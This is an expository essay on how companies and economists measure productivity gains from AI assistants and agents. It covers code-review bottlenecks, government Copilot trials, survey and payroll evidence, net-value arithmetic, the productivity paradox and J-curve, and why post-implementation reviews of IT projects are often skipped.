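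Work can also pile up at the next step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which another programmer checks a change before the team accepts it. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it covers far more ordinary work than METR's trials did.

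A team might write 50 changes a week and have just enough reviewers to check them. If agents raise that to 80 changes but each review takes 25% longer, the reviewers can check only 40. The team then delivers 20% less than before, even though its programmers write 60% more.

Data from software suppliers fit this account. The publisher O'Reilly reports an analysis by CircleCI, whose service automatically tests code changes. Testing activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity fell 7% on the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams normally release from. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. Both suppliers sell tools for managing such problems, so they have a reason to draw attention to them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts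 worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study with a similar gap between code written and new software released.

Better models should reduce the need for correction, but they have not removed it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A flawed draft can still save time, but if its faults are hard to find, checking it may take as long as doing the work.

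### Two evaluations of Copilot in the British government

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a year of 220 working days, that is about 95 hours, or nearly 13 working days. But the participants estimated the savings themselves, and METR's first trial shows how wrong such estimates can be.

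The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot of 1,000 Copilot licenses over the same period and was more cautious in its conclusions. Its 2025 report compared how people performed particular tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They produced slides faster but less well, and analyzed Excel data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity, although testing this was not a main aim of the evaluation.

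These results are compatible, because people can save time on some tasks without their department producing more. The slides also show why quality matters. If Copilot saves someone seven minutes on a presentation but a colleague then spends ten minutes fixing it, the first person will truthfully report a saving even though the department has lost three minutes.

Copilot can still be worth buying even if the estimate is inflated. At a hypothetical labor cost of $45 an hour, saving 26 minutes a day over 20 working days would be worth $390 a month, compared with a list price of $30. The license would pay for itself if only 8% of the reported time were real and useful, before counting training and idle seats. For an agent that costs more to run and supervise, that share would have to be much higher.

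### Why payroll records may show nothing

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots seemed useful, and linked their answers to administrative data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. But the chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

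Workers may have overestimated their savings, but the records could look the same even if their reports were accurate. An employee who saves 3 percent of a 40-hour week, or 72 minutes, usually still stays at work and gets paid for 40 hours, so recorded hours don't change. The extra time may go into more output, more careful work or longer breaks, and payroll data doesn't show which.

Earnings are also an indirect measure of productivity, because the employer decides how much of a gain to share. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. If a worker became 3% more productive and received 5% of the gain, earnings would rise by 0.15%, too little for even this large study to detect.

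The Danish results are therefore good evidence that chatbots had not yet noticeably changed pay or paid hours. They are much weaker evidence about productivity, and they concern chatbots in 2023 and 2024 rather than agents that complete whole tasks. A company has better records for measuring productivity than a national statistics office does, including how many cases it finished, how many it had to reopen, and how much it paid for overtime and contractors.

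### How teams judge agents already in use

Many teams that run agents judge them by how much time they save. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents that were in production or a pilot. Four-fifths of the survey respondents said they used agents to increase productivity, and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks. Only 12% mentioned reducing risk, which takes longer to verify. The interviewed teams commonly compared the total time a task took with an agent to the total time it took with the alternative.

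Completion time can overstate the labor saved because it includes waiting. Suppose a request sits in a nurse's queue for two days and then takes ten minutes to handle. An agent that prepares a result in five minutes cuts completion time by more than 99%. If the nurse still needs six minutes to check that result, the labor saving is four minutes. The faster answer may matter a lot to the patient, but it doesn't free two days of anyone's time. Some interviewees reported that agents that take minutes were ten times as fast as people, which may partly reflect staff shortages that left requests waiting.

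Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Some agents did something new, while others replaced a mixture of people, documents and old software that was hard to measure as a whole. Most teams (74%) also relied on people to evaluate the agent's output, and a team that measures only the agent's speed leaves out this labor.

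The sample probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because Pan and colleagues excluded projects that companies had abandoned before they reached real users. They found many participants through their own professional networks, and company policy determined which teams could give interviews. All the survey questions were optional, and the one on evaluation methods got only 31 answers. If about as many people answered the question on baselines, 39% would be about a dozen teams. The study also ended in November 2025, so it is better evidence of how early adopters measured gains than of how well agents perform now.

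In *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, Huwyler (2025) calls gains "phantom benefits" when a company wrongly credits them to AI because it didn't measure a baseline, and recommends timing the existing work for two to four weeks before introducing AI. Huwyler values freed hours at the full cost of employing someone, including facilities and management overhead. This is generous, because overhead costs such as rent don't fall when a clerk finishes a case 12 minutes early.

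### The net value of a month's work

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, propose a formula for deciding whether an agent is worth using for a particular kind of work:

net value = labor time saved + cost of errors avoided + extra revenue − computing − tools − oversight − expected losses.

Labor time is valued at the cost of employing the staff. Oversight covers approvals, exceptions and audits. Expected losses are the cost of the agent's mistakes multiplied by their probability. Ali and colleagues suggest that oversight and expected losses often dominate in financial services, where an agent that saves analysts' time may also make a serious misstatement more likely.

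Ali and colleagues proposed the formula but did not apply it to real data. In their study, a bank's staff scored ten agent platforms, mostly from suppliers' demonstrations. The scores for supposedly separate abilities rose and fell together so closely that the staff may have been rating their overall impression of each platform. Ali and colleagues therefore want companies to measure every term of the formula in a pilot.

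The formula has no separate term for rework, meaning the cost of fixing the agent's output. It also counts all the time saved as a benefit, whatever people do with it. A hypothetical month shows how much these two omissions can matter. A company uses an agent on 10,000 cases and saves 12 minutes on each, or 2,000 hours in total. At $45 an hour, the time is worth $90,000. The costs come to $54,500:

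| | All freed time put to use | 40% put to use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of time saved | $90,000 | $36,000 |
| Oversight | −$22,500 | −$22,500 |
| Computing | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Rework | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| Expected losses | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Net value | $35,500 | −$18,500 |

The agent performs equally well in both columns. It breaks even when the company uses about 61% of the freed time (54,500 ÷ 90,000). A business case that included only the first line would show a benefit of $90,000 in both columns.

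Two thousand hours is about a month's work for a dozen full-time employees, but the company saves it 12 minutes at a time. To turn that time into money, the company has to pay for fewer hours, perhaps by cutting overtime or contractors, or get more useful work from the hours it pays for. If it cuts overtime and contractors by 500 hours, and its staff complete extra work that would otherwise have taken 300 hours, it has used 800 of the 2,000 hours, or 40%. If there is no backlog and staffing stays the same, it may use almost none.

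The loss also depends on who does the checking. The table charges oversight and rework in full, which is right if the company hires people for them or takes staff away from other useful work. But the same clerks might do this work in the time the agent has freed. At $45 an hour, the oversight and rework charges equal 700 hours, which leaves 1,300 hours free. If the company uses 40% of those, they are worth $23,400, just above the $23,000 it spends on computing and expected losses. The break-even share falls to about 39%. The company therefore can't tell whether the agent lost money without knowing whether the checking displaced other useful work.

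### Quality, speed and new work

Supporters of agents may reply that hours saved are the wrong measure. An agent might catch errors that tired staff miss, answer a customer in minutes rather than days, or do work the company could never afford before. These can be the main benefits, and a company that counts only labor savings may cancel an agent it should keep.

The formula includes two of these effects, avoided errors and extra revenue, but the hypothetical month set both to zero. If each error costs the company $50 to fix, preventing 370 more errors among the 10,000 cases would offset the $18,500 loss. Faster service can also raise revenue if customers who get an answer the same day are more likely to stay. But the company has to measure these effects just as it measures time. Quality can also get worse, as it did with the British civil servants' slides and spreadsheets, so a company that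 counts the errors an agent prevents must also count the ones it introduces.

Work that a company would not have done without an agent is harder to value. Suppose an agent builds a dashboard for $10 that would have taken an employee ten hours, or $450. Recording a saving of $440 would probably overstate the benefit, because the company had chosen not to build the dashboard at $450, which suggests that it was worth less than that. If someone would still want it at $10, it is worth between $10 and $450. It could be worth more if the company wanted it but had no one who could build it.

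*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general model. It distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do with AI, and the gain in value. The gain on the old tasks tends to understate the gain in value because it ignores useful changes in which tasks people do. The gain on the new tasks overstates it because people take on tasks that were not worth the time they took without AI.

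For example, suppose an analyst produces ten reports a week at three hours each and ten charts at an hour each. An agent cuts the time for a chart to six minutes but doesn't help with reports. The old 40-hour workload now takes 31 hours, a gain of 1.29 times. The analyst switches to 12 reports and 40 charts a week, which take 40 hours with the agent and would have taken 76 without it, a gain of 1.9 times. The true gain in value lies between 1.29 and 1.9 times, depending on what the 30 extra charts are worth to the people who receive them.

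Agents also let people attempt work outside their training, which can look like a gain if no one compares the results with a specialist's. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks beyond their expertise. AI helped everyone come up with ideas equally well, but people whose skills were far from the subject performed 13% worse than specialists at carrying out the work. Work of that quality may be good enough for an internal memo that no specialist had time to write, but not for a contract.

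## The productivity paradox and delayed returns

A company that finds no gain from its software may conclude that the benefits are real but missing from its records, or that they have not arrived yet. Either explanation can be true, but either can also be used to defend a system that achieves nothing. Economists have faced the same problem with national economies since 1987, when the growth economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

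Productivity is output relative to the inputs that produce it, most simply output per hour of work. Solow observed that heavy spending on computers did not bring visible productivity growth, and this became known as the productivity paradox. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reported that computing power in the American economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970, while productivity in services seemed to have stagnated. The studies of businesses it reviewed were no more encouraging. One study of 60 business units found that computers had added roughly nothing to output over five years, and another estimated that manufacturers got 80 cents of value from each extra dollar they spent on IT.

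Part of the paradox arose because the country's stock of IT was small relative to its economy. Brynjolfsson estimated that the stock was worth about 10% of a year's output. A 20% return would have raised output by 2%, spread over the 30 years it took to build up the stock. That is less than 0.1% a year, too little to separate from everything else that affects an economy. National statistics at that time therefore could not have shown whether computers were a good investment or a fairly bad one.

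### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations into four groups, which predict different things:

| Explanation | Firms that invest | The economy |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Gains in quality, variety or speed that accounts miss | Real growth exceeds recorded growth, especially where output is hard to measure |
| Lags | Poor returns at first, better ones later | Growth picks up after a delay |
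| Redistribution | Higher sales and profits, taken from rivals | No gain, now or later |
| Mismanagement | Little or no gain | No gain unless management improves |

Cash machines are an example of mismeasurement, because the convenience of withdrawing money at midnight was not counted in the statistics. The machines also led people to write fewer checks, which could lower a bank's recorded productivity. However, mismeasurement can hide the effect of computers only if it gets worse as computers spread, because statistics that always miss the same share of output still record growth correctly. Skeptics also pointed out that service had gotten worse by many measures, and doubted that customers gained much from six dozen brands of breakfast cereal.

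In the best-known example of delayed returns, factories that replaced steam with electric motors saw no major productivity gains for about 20 years. The gains came when companies built new factories with machines arranged to suit the flow of work instead of the position of the power shafts. Brynjolfsson cited a study in which IT's strongest effects on organizations took two to three years to appear.

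Redistribution would occur if, for example, a retailer used software to win customers from a competitor without serving anyone better. The retailer's own records would show a real benefit, and firms that spent too little on IT would lose sales.

The mismanagement explanation is that managers buy systems that do not earn back their cost, or let the time saved go unused. Brynjolfsson thought measurement problems might account for most of the gap between expectations and results, but that the research could not settle the question.

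### What larger samples of firms showed

If mismanagement were the main explanation, firms with more computers should not produce more than similar firms with fewer. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this with data on 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991, in work that first circulated as *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems* and appeared in 1996 as *Paradox Lost?*. Each additional dollar of computer capital was associated with about 81 cents of additional output a year, before depreciation. A computer that lasted three years would lose about 33 cents of each dollar a year, leaving a still very high net return of about 48 cents.

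The finding that firms with more computers produced more was strong evidence against the idea that firms were generally wasting their money on computers. It did not rule out the possibility that these firms took their extra sales from other firms. It also did not show that computers caused the difference, since well-run firms may both produce more and buy more computers.

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared each of 527 large firms with itself between 1987 and 1994, much as Devaraj and Kohli did with hospitals. Over one year, firms that added computers gained about as much as they would from a normal investment. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. They concluded that computers pay off fully only after complementary investment in the training, process redesign and reorganization that the technology needs. The one-year estimate may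 also be too low, because errors in a firm's annual computer figures obscure a one-year change more than a seven-year one.

Enterprise planning systems offered a closer test because they have a clear starting date. Hitt, Wu and Zhou, in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002), combined license records from the supplier SAP with the accounts of public companies. Firms that adopted the system did better than others on many financial measures, but their performance and productivity slowed shortly after implementation. Investors still valued the adopters more highly, though the data ended too early to show whether they were right.

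Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu's *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (2006) dealt more directly with the problem that better firms may buy more software. It used records on 623 large public companies that had bought from one supplier between 1998 and 2005, including the date each company bought a system and the date it went live, often years later. If software leads to success, performance should improve when people start using the system, whereas if success leads to software purchases, companies should already be doing well when they buy.

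Companies' performance was unrelated to buying a planning system but was higher once the system went live. For customer management and supply chain software, which companies usually installed later, performance was higher both at purchase and at go-live. Aral and colleagues inferred a cycle in which companies gain from a planning system and then buy more software. A simple comparison of heavy and light software buyers would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the later products. Performance after go-live is also an imperfect measure of the software's benefit, because a company in trouble may postpone its launch and a well-managed one may launch sooner.

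### The limits of mismeasurement

Two later studies make it harder to assume that the missing gains were there all along. The first, *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014) by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, examined American manufacturing industries that use IT. Depending on the measure, it found some evidence that productivity grew faster in the industries that used IT most, but none after the late 1990s. Where productivity rose, it was because employment fell even faster than output. If an industry's output drops from 1,000 units to 900 while its workforce drops from 100 to 80, output per worker rises by 12.5% even though the industry is shrinking. If IT were making these industries' products cheaper and better, one would expect their output to rise.

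American productivity growth fell again after 2004, and some people argued that the statistics were missing free digital products such as search engines and online maps. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that the slowdown had reduced annual output by at least $2.7 trillion, far more than researchers' estimates of what those products were worth to consumers. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced the most information technology.

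Syverson also helped develop the most influential argument that statistics understate the returns to new technology. This later work doesn't contradict the 2017 article because it concerns investments that companies don't record, rather than products that consumers get for free.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Companies have to reorganize to use them well. Accountants record a new machine as an asset but treat the wages of the people who redesign work around it as an expense.

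In a hypothetical company, 100 workers make 1,000 units a year. The company buys a new system, and five of the workers spend a year redesigning how everyone does the job, so it makes only 950 units. The next year all 100 are back to making units, and they make 1,040. Recorded productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 9.5%.

The redesign was an investment that nobody recorded. If the company valued it at its cost, 50 units of lost output, total output in the first year would still be 1,000 and productivity would not have fallen. In the second year, the company would count the new way of working as capital and attribute part of the extra output to it. Leaving the redesign out therefore makes productivity look too low while people are building the asset and too high once they are using it. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

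The redesign cost 50 units and adds 40 a year, so it pays for itself in 15 months if the improvement lasts and would not have happened anyway. If the company would have reached 1,020 units a year without the redesign, it adds only 20 a year and takes two and a half years to pay for itself.

For an economy with one type of new capital, the error in productivity growth is:

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (investment growth − capital growth)

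In this formula, h is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of recorded investment, s is recorded investment as a share of output, and productivity means total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. Suppose companies make $2 of hidden investment for every recorded dollar, and recorded investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 20% a year and the capital stock by 5%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points (2 × 0.02 × 0.15). If investment growth later slows to 2% while the stock grows by 10%, they overstate productivity growth by about 0.3 points. When investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if the hidden investment continues.

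Nobody can observe h directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the difference may reflect assets that accountants missed. For example, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of market value, depending on which other factors they included.

In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, after allowing for hidden investment in computer hardware and software. A revised working-paper abstract gives a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004. The official figures would therefore have understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years, long after computers had become ordinary office equipment.

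These estimates depend on share prices being a good guide to hidden assets, but a company's shares may also be expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic. This is a serious problem for AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Applying the same method now would count any excess optimism about those companies as evidence of hidden investment.

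### Real losses at American factories

A fall in recorded productivity can also be a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the J-curve inside manufacturing businesses, using Census Bureau surveys about AI use in 2017 and 2021. The data predate the widespread use of chatbots and agents, so the AI consisted of systems such as machine vision and automated forecasting.

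Three methods gave very different estimates of the productivity loss associated with AI. In one, McElheran and colleagues compared plants in 2021, adjusting for management, equipment and other software. Plants that used AI more intensively (by one standard deviation) were 1.33% less productive. Another method used a separate panel of about 55,000 firms to compare each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, and gave a loss of around 2%.

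The third method gave a loss of 44%. It relied on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI, and assumed that this expertise affected a plant's results only through its use of AI. The result applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. It is therefore not an estimate of the typical loss from adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as one. The Census Bureau's version of the paper describes the evidence for the J-curve as causal, but the December 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues presents this method as one part of a larger body of evidence.

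The losses were at least partly real. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut workers. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline staff, and this change could explain about half of their estimated loss. The five workers in the earlier example gave up output to create something useful, but a plant that drops these practices loses output without gaining an asset.

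Firms that used AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 did grow faster in sales, employment and labor productivity. These results leave out firms that closed, so they may overstate how well the whole group did. If ten firms each make 100 units, two close and the other eight grow to 110, the survivors have grown by 10% while the group's output has fallen by 12%. The results fit a J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues did not know exactly when each firm had adopted AI, so they could not establish when the gains began to exceed the losses.

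### What executives have seen so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI in firms. It surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect across all firms was a gain of 0.29%. If the other 11% account for all of that gain, their average gain was about 2.6%.

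The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about five times as much. Their past forecasts of their own sales and employment were fairly accurate, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously. But unlike a sales forecast, an estimate of AI's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, and an executive who answers "no effect" may never have checked.

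A forecast for "the next three years" also has a later end date each time someone repeats the question. British executives expected a gain of 1.5% when the researchers asked in early 2025, and 1.9% about nine months later. The three years in the first forecast still end in early 2028, whatever the executives predict by then.

Another survey, of nearly 750 American executives, gives larger estimates (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*). On average, the executives estimated that AI raised labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Differences in the samples and questions probably explain some of the gap between the surveys. A later article by Baslandze and colleagues, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reports that measured gains were smaller than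 the gains executives perceived. The measurements may have missed improvements in products, or the executives may have overestimated the effect, as the developers in METR's study did.

### AI and national productivity

American productivity has grown faster since AI became popular, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), Syverson calculates that labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve similarly conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes.

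If AI were responsible, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson finds this relationship, but it is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail productivity accelerated although few retailers used AI, and excluding retail makes the relationship more than twice as strong. But excluding retail because it does not fit the theory is a poor way to test it. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also find faster growth in industries that use more AI, but AI adoption explains little of the overall shift.

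Some economists read the figures more favorably. In March 2026, Alex Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised national data were starting to show gains from AI. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. By contrast, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that total factor productivity did not explain the gains of 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026.

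Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between these. In November 2026, Furman wrote that a small productivity gain from AI was beginning to appear, but the signs were "debatable and not large". In the interview with Feng in July, Furman suggested that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% altogether, so by this estimate most of the growth came from other causes.

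These gains are distinct from the effect of building data centers. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the construction boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of rising share prices on spending. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the additional investment went to imports. Both figures reflect money spent on AI and don't measure whether the customers who use those data centers get their money's worth. A Federal Reserve (2026) note from July proposes tracking indicators to see whether AI's effects are spreading beyond investment.

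A small average gain in national productivity could also hide large differences between firms. Furman divides companies into those that have lost productivity while working out how to use AI, a majority that have barely used it, and perhaps 10% that have gained a lot. If all firms were the same size, and 10% became 10% more productive, 20% became 3% less productive, and the rest did not change, average productivity would rise by only 0.4%.

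### How far this evidence applies to agents

Very little of this evidence is about AI agents. McElheran and colleagues studied industrial systems that make predictions. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues covered text generation, image processing, robotics and several other uses, but had no category for agents. National statistics combine every kind of AI with everything else companies do. Both the poor early results and any later improvement are therefore weak evidence about the value of agents.

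Agents could shorten the J-curve, because they can do some of the work of adapting a company's systems, such as writing software to connect databases. But the J-curve assumes that a company can keep using what it has built, and new AI models could reduce the value of that investment by making it obsolete. The company in the earlier example gave up 50 units to gain 40 a year, so its new process must last 15 months to break even. If a new model makes the process obsolete after 12, the company loses ten units. It could then redesign the work for the new model, lose ten more, and describe each loss as an investment. Nobody has yet measured how long such redesigns remain useful.

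### Telling a delayed return from none

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is among those who have applied Solow's remark to AI (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is encouraging because computers did eventually raise productivity. But people chose steam, electricity and computers as examples knowing that they had succeeded. A technology that never pays off also begins with high costs and poor results.

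The J-curve is difficult to test with national data, as Syverson's advice about AI shows. Syverson argues that the longer the recent growth continues, the more plausible it is that AI is an important cause. Yet slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect, because the statistics can understate productivity for well over a decade. Both claims are reasonable, but together they allow strong growth to count as evidence for AI's effect while weak growth hardly counts against it, at least for many years.

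National productivity gains from a new technology take decades partly because companies adopt it at different times. If every company needed two years to benefit but adoption was spread over 20, the full national gain would take about 22 years. A company still waiting to benefit in its sixth year therefore should not cite the national delay as justification.

A date makes the claim testable. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its agent will ever pay off and that, if it does, there is an 80% chance of seeing the gain within 18 months. Assume also that a worthless agent would show no gain. If 18 months pass without one, the chance that the agent will pay off falls to 23%:

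(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.23

A manager who promises only that an AI agent's benefits will come eventually has not said when a successful agent's results should start to differ from a useless one's. After 18 months without a gain, or even five years, the manager can still estimate a 60% chance of success.

The company can also look for evidence of the hidden investment. If five people have spent a year redesigning the work, they should be able to point to new procedures in use, staff who have learned them and old steps that have disappeared. The company should record the hours they spent so it knows how large the later gain has to be. If the only sign of investment is that output fell, the company has no reason to expect a recovery.

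Introducing an agent in different offices at different times gives a stronger test. Suppose three offices start six months apart. If the delay comes from learning and reorganization, each office should begin to improve after roughly the same number of months of use. If all three improve in the same month, something else probably changed, such as the market or the model behind the agent. If the model was the cause, the agent had not been good enough before, and the offices that started early may have gained little from their extra months of use.

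## Why reviews after implementation were skipped or changed nothing

A deadline for results is useful only if someone checks whether they were achieved. A post-implementation review does this by assessing, once a system is in use, whether it delivered what was promised in its business case. Writers on IT management have long recommended such reviews, but *The politics of post-implementation reviews* (Dovey, Gwillim and Wieder, 2005) reports that studies of practice show few organizations carry out any substantial evaluation of finished IT projects.

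### What a review involves

Suppose a water company spends $900,000 on software that plans its repair technicians' routes. A reviewer first has to find what the business case promised, which was that technicians would complete five repairs a day instead of four. The reviewer also needs a record of any later changes to that target. Otherwise, a project team that lowered it to 4.5 halfway through could claim to have met its target without the reviewer knowing it had been lowered.

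Next, the reviewer measures performance against the baseline. Technicians completed 4.0 repairs a day before the software and complete 4.8 now. The reviewer then has to work out how much of that increase came from the software. In a district that didn't get the software, repairs rose about 7% over the same period, from 4.1 a day to 4.4. At that rate, the technicians with the software would have reached 4.3 anyway, so the software added half a repair a day, which is half the gain projected in the business case.

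The $900,000 is already spent, so the decision about what to do next depends only on future costs and benefits. If the software costs $100,000 a year to run and the extra half repair is worth $250,000, the company should keep it, even though it delivered less than promised. The company might also find out why technicians ignore some of the routes and fix the cause.

Finally, the company has to pass on the lesson, so that the next team to propose similar software starts its estimate from half an extra repair a day instead of one. Records like this would also supply the "usual value" that Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse requires.

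*Post Implementation Review*, official guidance from the Hong Kong government's IT office (OGCIO), lists what to check after a computer project: whether it met its objectives, how it used resources, whether it kept to its schedule, what needs improving, and whether the benefits appeared, "including savings in posts". Saved posts are a good thing to check because a department has either given them up or kept them. But the list has no item for what would have happened without the system, and the guidance assigns the review to the users and the project team, who have a stake in the result.

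### Reviews that closed the project

Kumar (1990), in *Post Implementation Evaluation of Computer-Based Information Systems*, surveyed 92 organizations and found that developers did much of the evaluation of their own systems. They mostly checked the quality of the system's information, such as its accuracy and timeliness, and whether users were satisfied. They looked much less often at how the system had affected the organization. The main purpose was to close the project so that the developers could hand the system over and move on, rather than to improve the system.

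A review with this purpose has to take place near the end of the project, before most benefits can appear. The water company's developers could confirm in the first week that the software produced sensible routes, but nobody could know by then how many repairs technicians would complete over a year. An organization could therefore review every system it installed and still have no record of benefits, so the number of organizations that report holding reviews in a survey will overstate how many check benefits.

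Nelson (2005) set out a broader test in *Project Retrospectives*, a study of structured reviews of finished IT projects. Three of its six criteria cover the project itself (time, cost and product), and the rest cover what follows: whether people use the system, whether the organization learned anything that helps with later projects, and whether the system has value. A project can do well on one group and badly on the other. The bank described by Peppard and colleagues would have passed on time, cost and product but failed on value, while another project can run a year late and still be worth far more than it cost.

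Formal rules don't guarantee a review. Dovey, Gwillim and Wieder studied the Australian offices of two global corporations and found political factors that discouraged reviews. They found no evidence that either company's practices for governing IT investments influenced whether it evaluated them afterward. Two companies are too few to show how common this is, but GAO found a similar problem at several federal agencies, which could not show that they followed their own written procedures for counting licenses. In 2016, Howard and Smith, in *The Factors Affecting the Lack of Post-project Reviews in IT Projects*, were still investigating why reviews were missing.

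Even very large projects often lacked plans for evaluation. *Evaluating Government Spending* (British National Audit Office, 2021) cites a 2019 analysis of major government projects worth £432 billion. Only 8% of that spending had robust plans for evaluating its impact, and 64% had no evaluation arrangements. These figures cover railways and military equipment as well as IT. The share of spending that was later evaluated well may have been even lower, because a plan doesn't guarantee a good evaluation.

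In *Success in IT Projects*, Thomas and Fernández (2008) studied how Australian companies defined and measured success, and found that projects tended to go better when companies agreed on a definition and measured against it. This is a useful contrast with the two corporations, which also operated in Australia. However, well-run companies may be more likely both to measure their projects and to succeed at them, so the study can't show how much the measuring helped.

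### Competing explanations

The lack of a usable forecast explains only part of the problem. Comparing results with the business case may be of little use if it promised only "better decisions", or if the people who wrote it inflated the numbers to win approval, as many admitted in the surveys by Ward and colleagues. But a reviewer can still ask whether the system is worth its running costs. The water company, for example, could decide whether to keep its software without the business case.

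Another explanation is that the people who could answer a reviewer's questions have left. Project teams usually break up when the system goes live, and the benefits may take two or three years to appear. Suppose four people know how the company measured its baseline, and each has a 20% chance of leaving every year, independently of the others. After three years, the chance that all four remain is 7% (0.8¹²), but the chance that at least one remains is 94%. Losing team members therefore makes reviews harder and slower, but should rarely make them impossible. A company can solve most of the problem by writing down how it measured the baseline.

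Reviews also cost money. CIO's *It Ain't Over . . . Until You Do the Post-Implementation Audit* describes the first such audit ordered by the chief information officer of Michael Baker Corporation, an engineering company with revenue of $405 million. He had plenty of anecdotes about a new purchasing system speeding up orders but no proof that it had made the company more efficient. According to CIO, managers who carry out these audits say they recover the cost on later projects, though these managers chose to do them.

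The same article describes an electronic survey that the insurer Sun Life sends to users. It takes at most 20 minutes, and more than half usually reply. Such a survey can quickly identify a confusing screen, but it is a poor way to measure benefits. If half of the users reply and 80% of them say the system helps, the share of all users who would say so could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Even if everyone replied, they might be wrong about the effect, as the developers in METR's first trial were.

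Cost is also a poor explanation for the missing evaluations in the British government's portfolio. A £1 million evaluation of a £1 billion project would cost 0.1% of the project's budget. If cost were the main obstacle, organizations would skip reviews of small projects but hold them for the largest ones.

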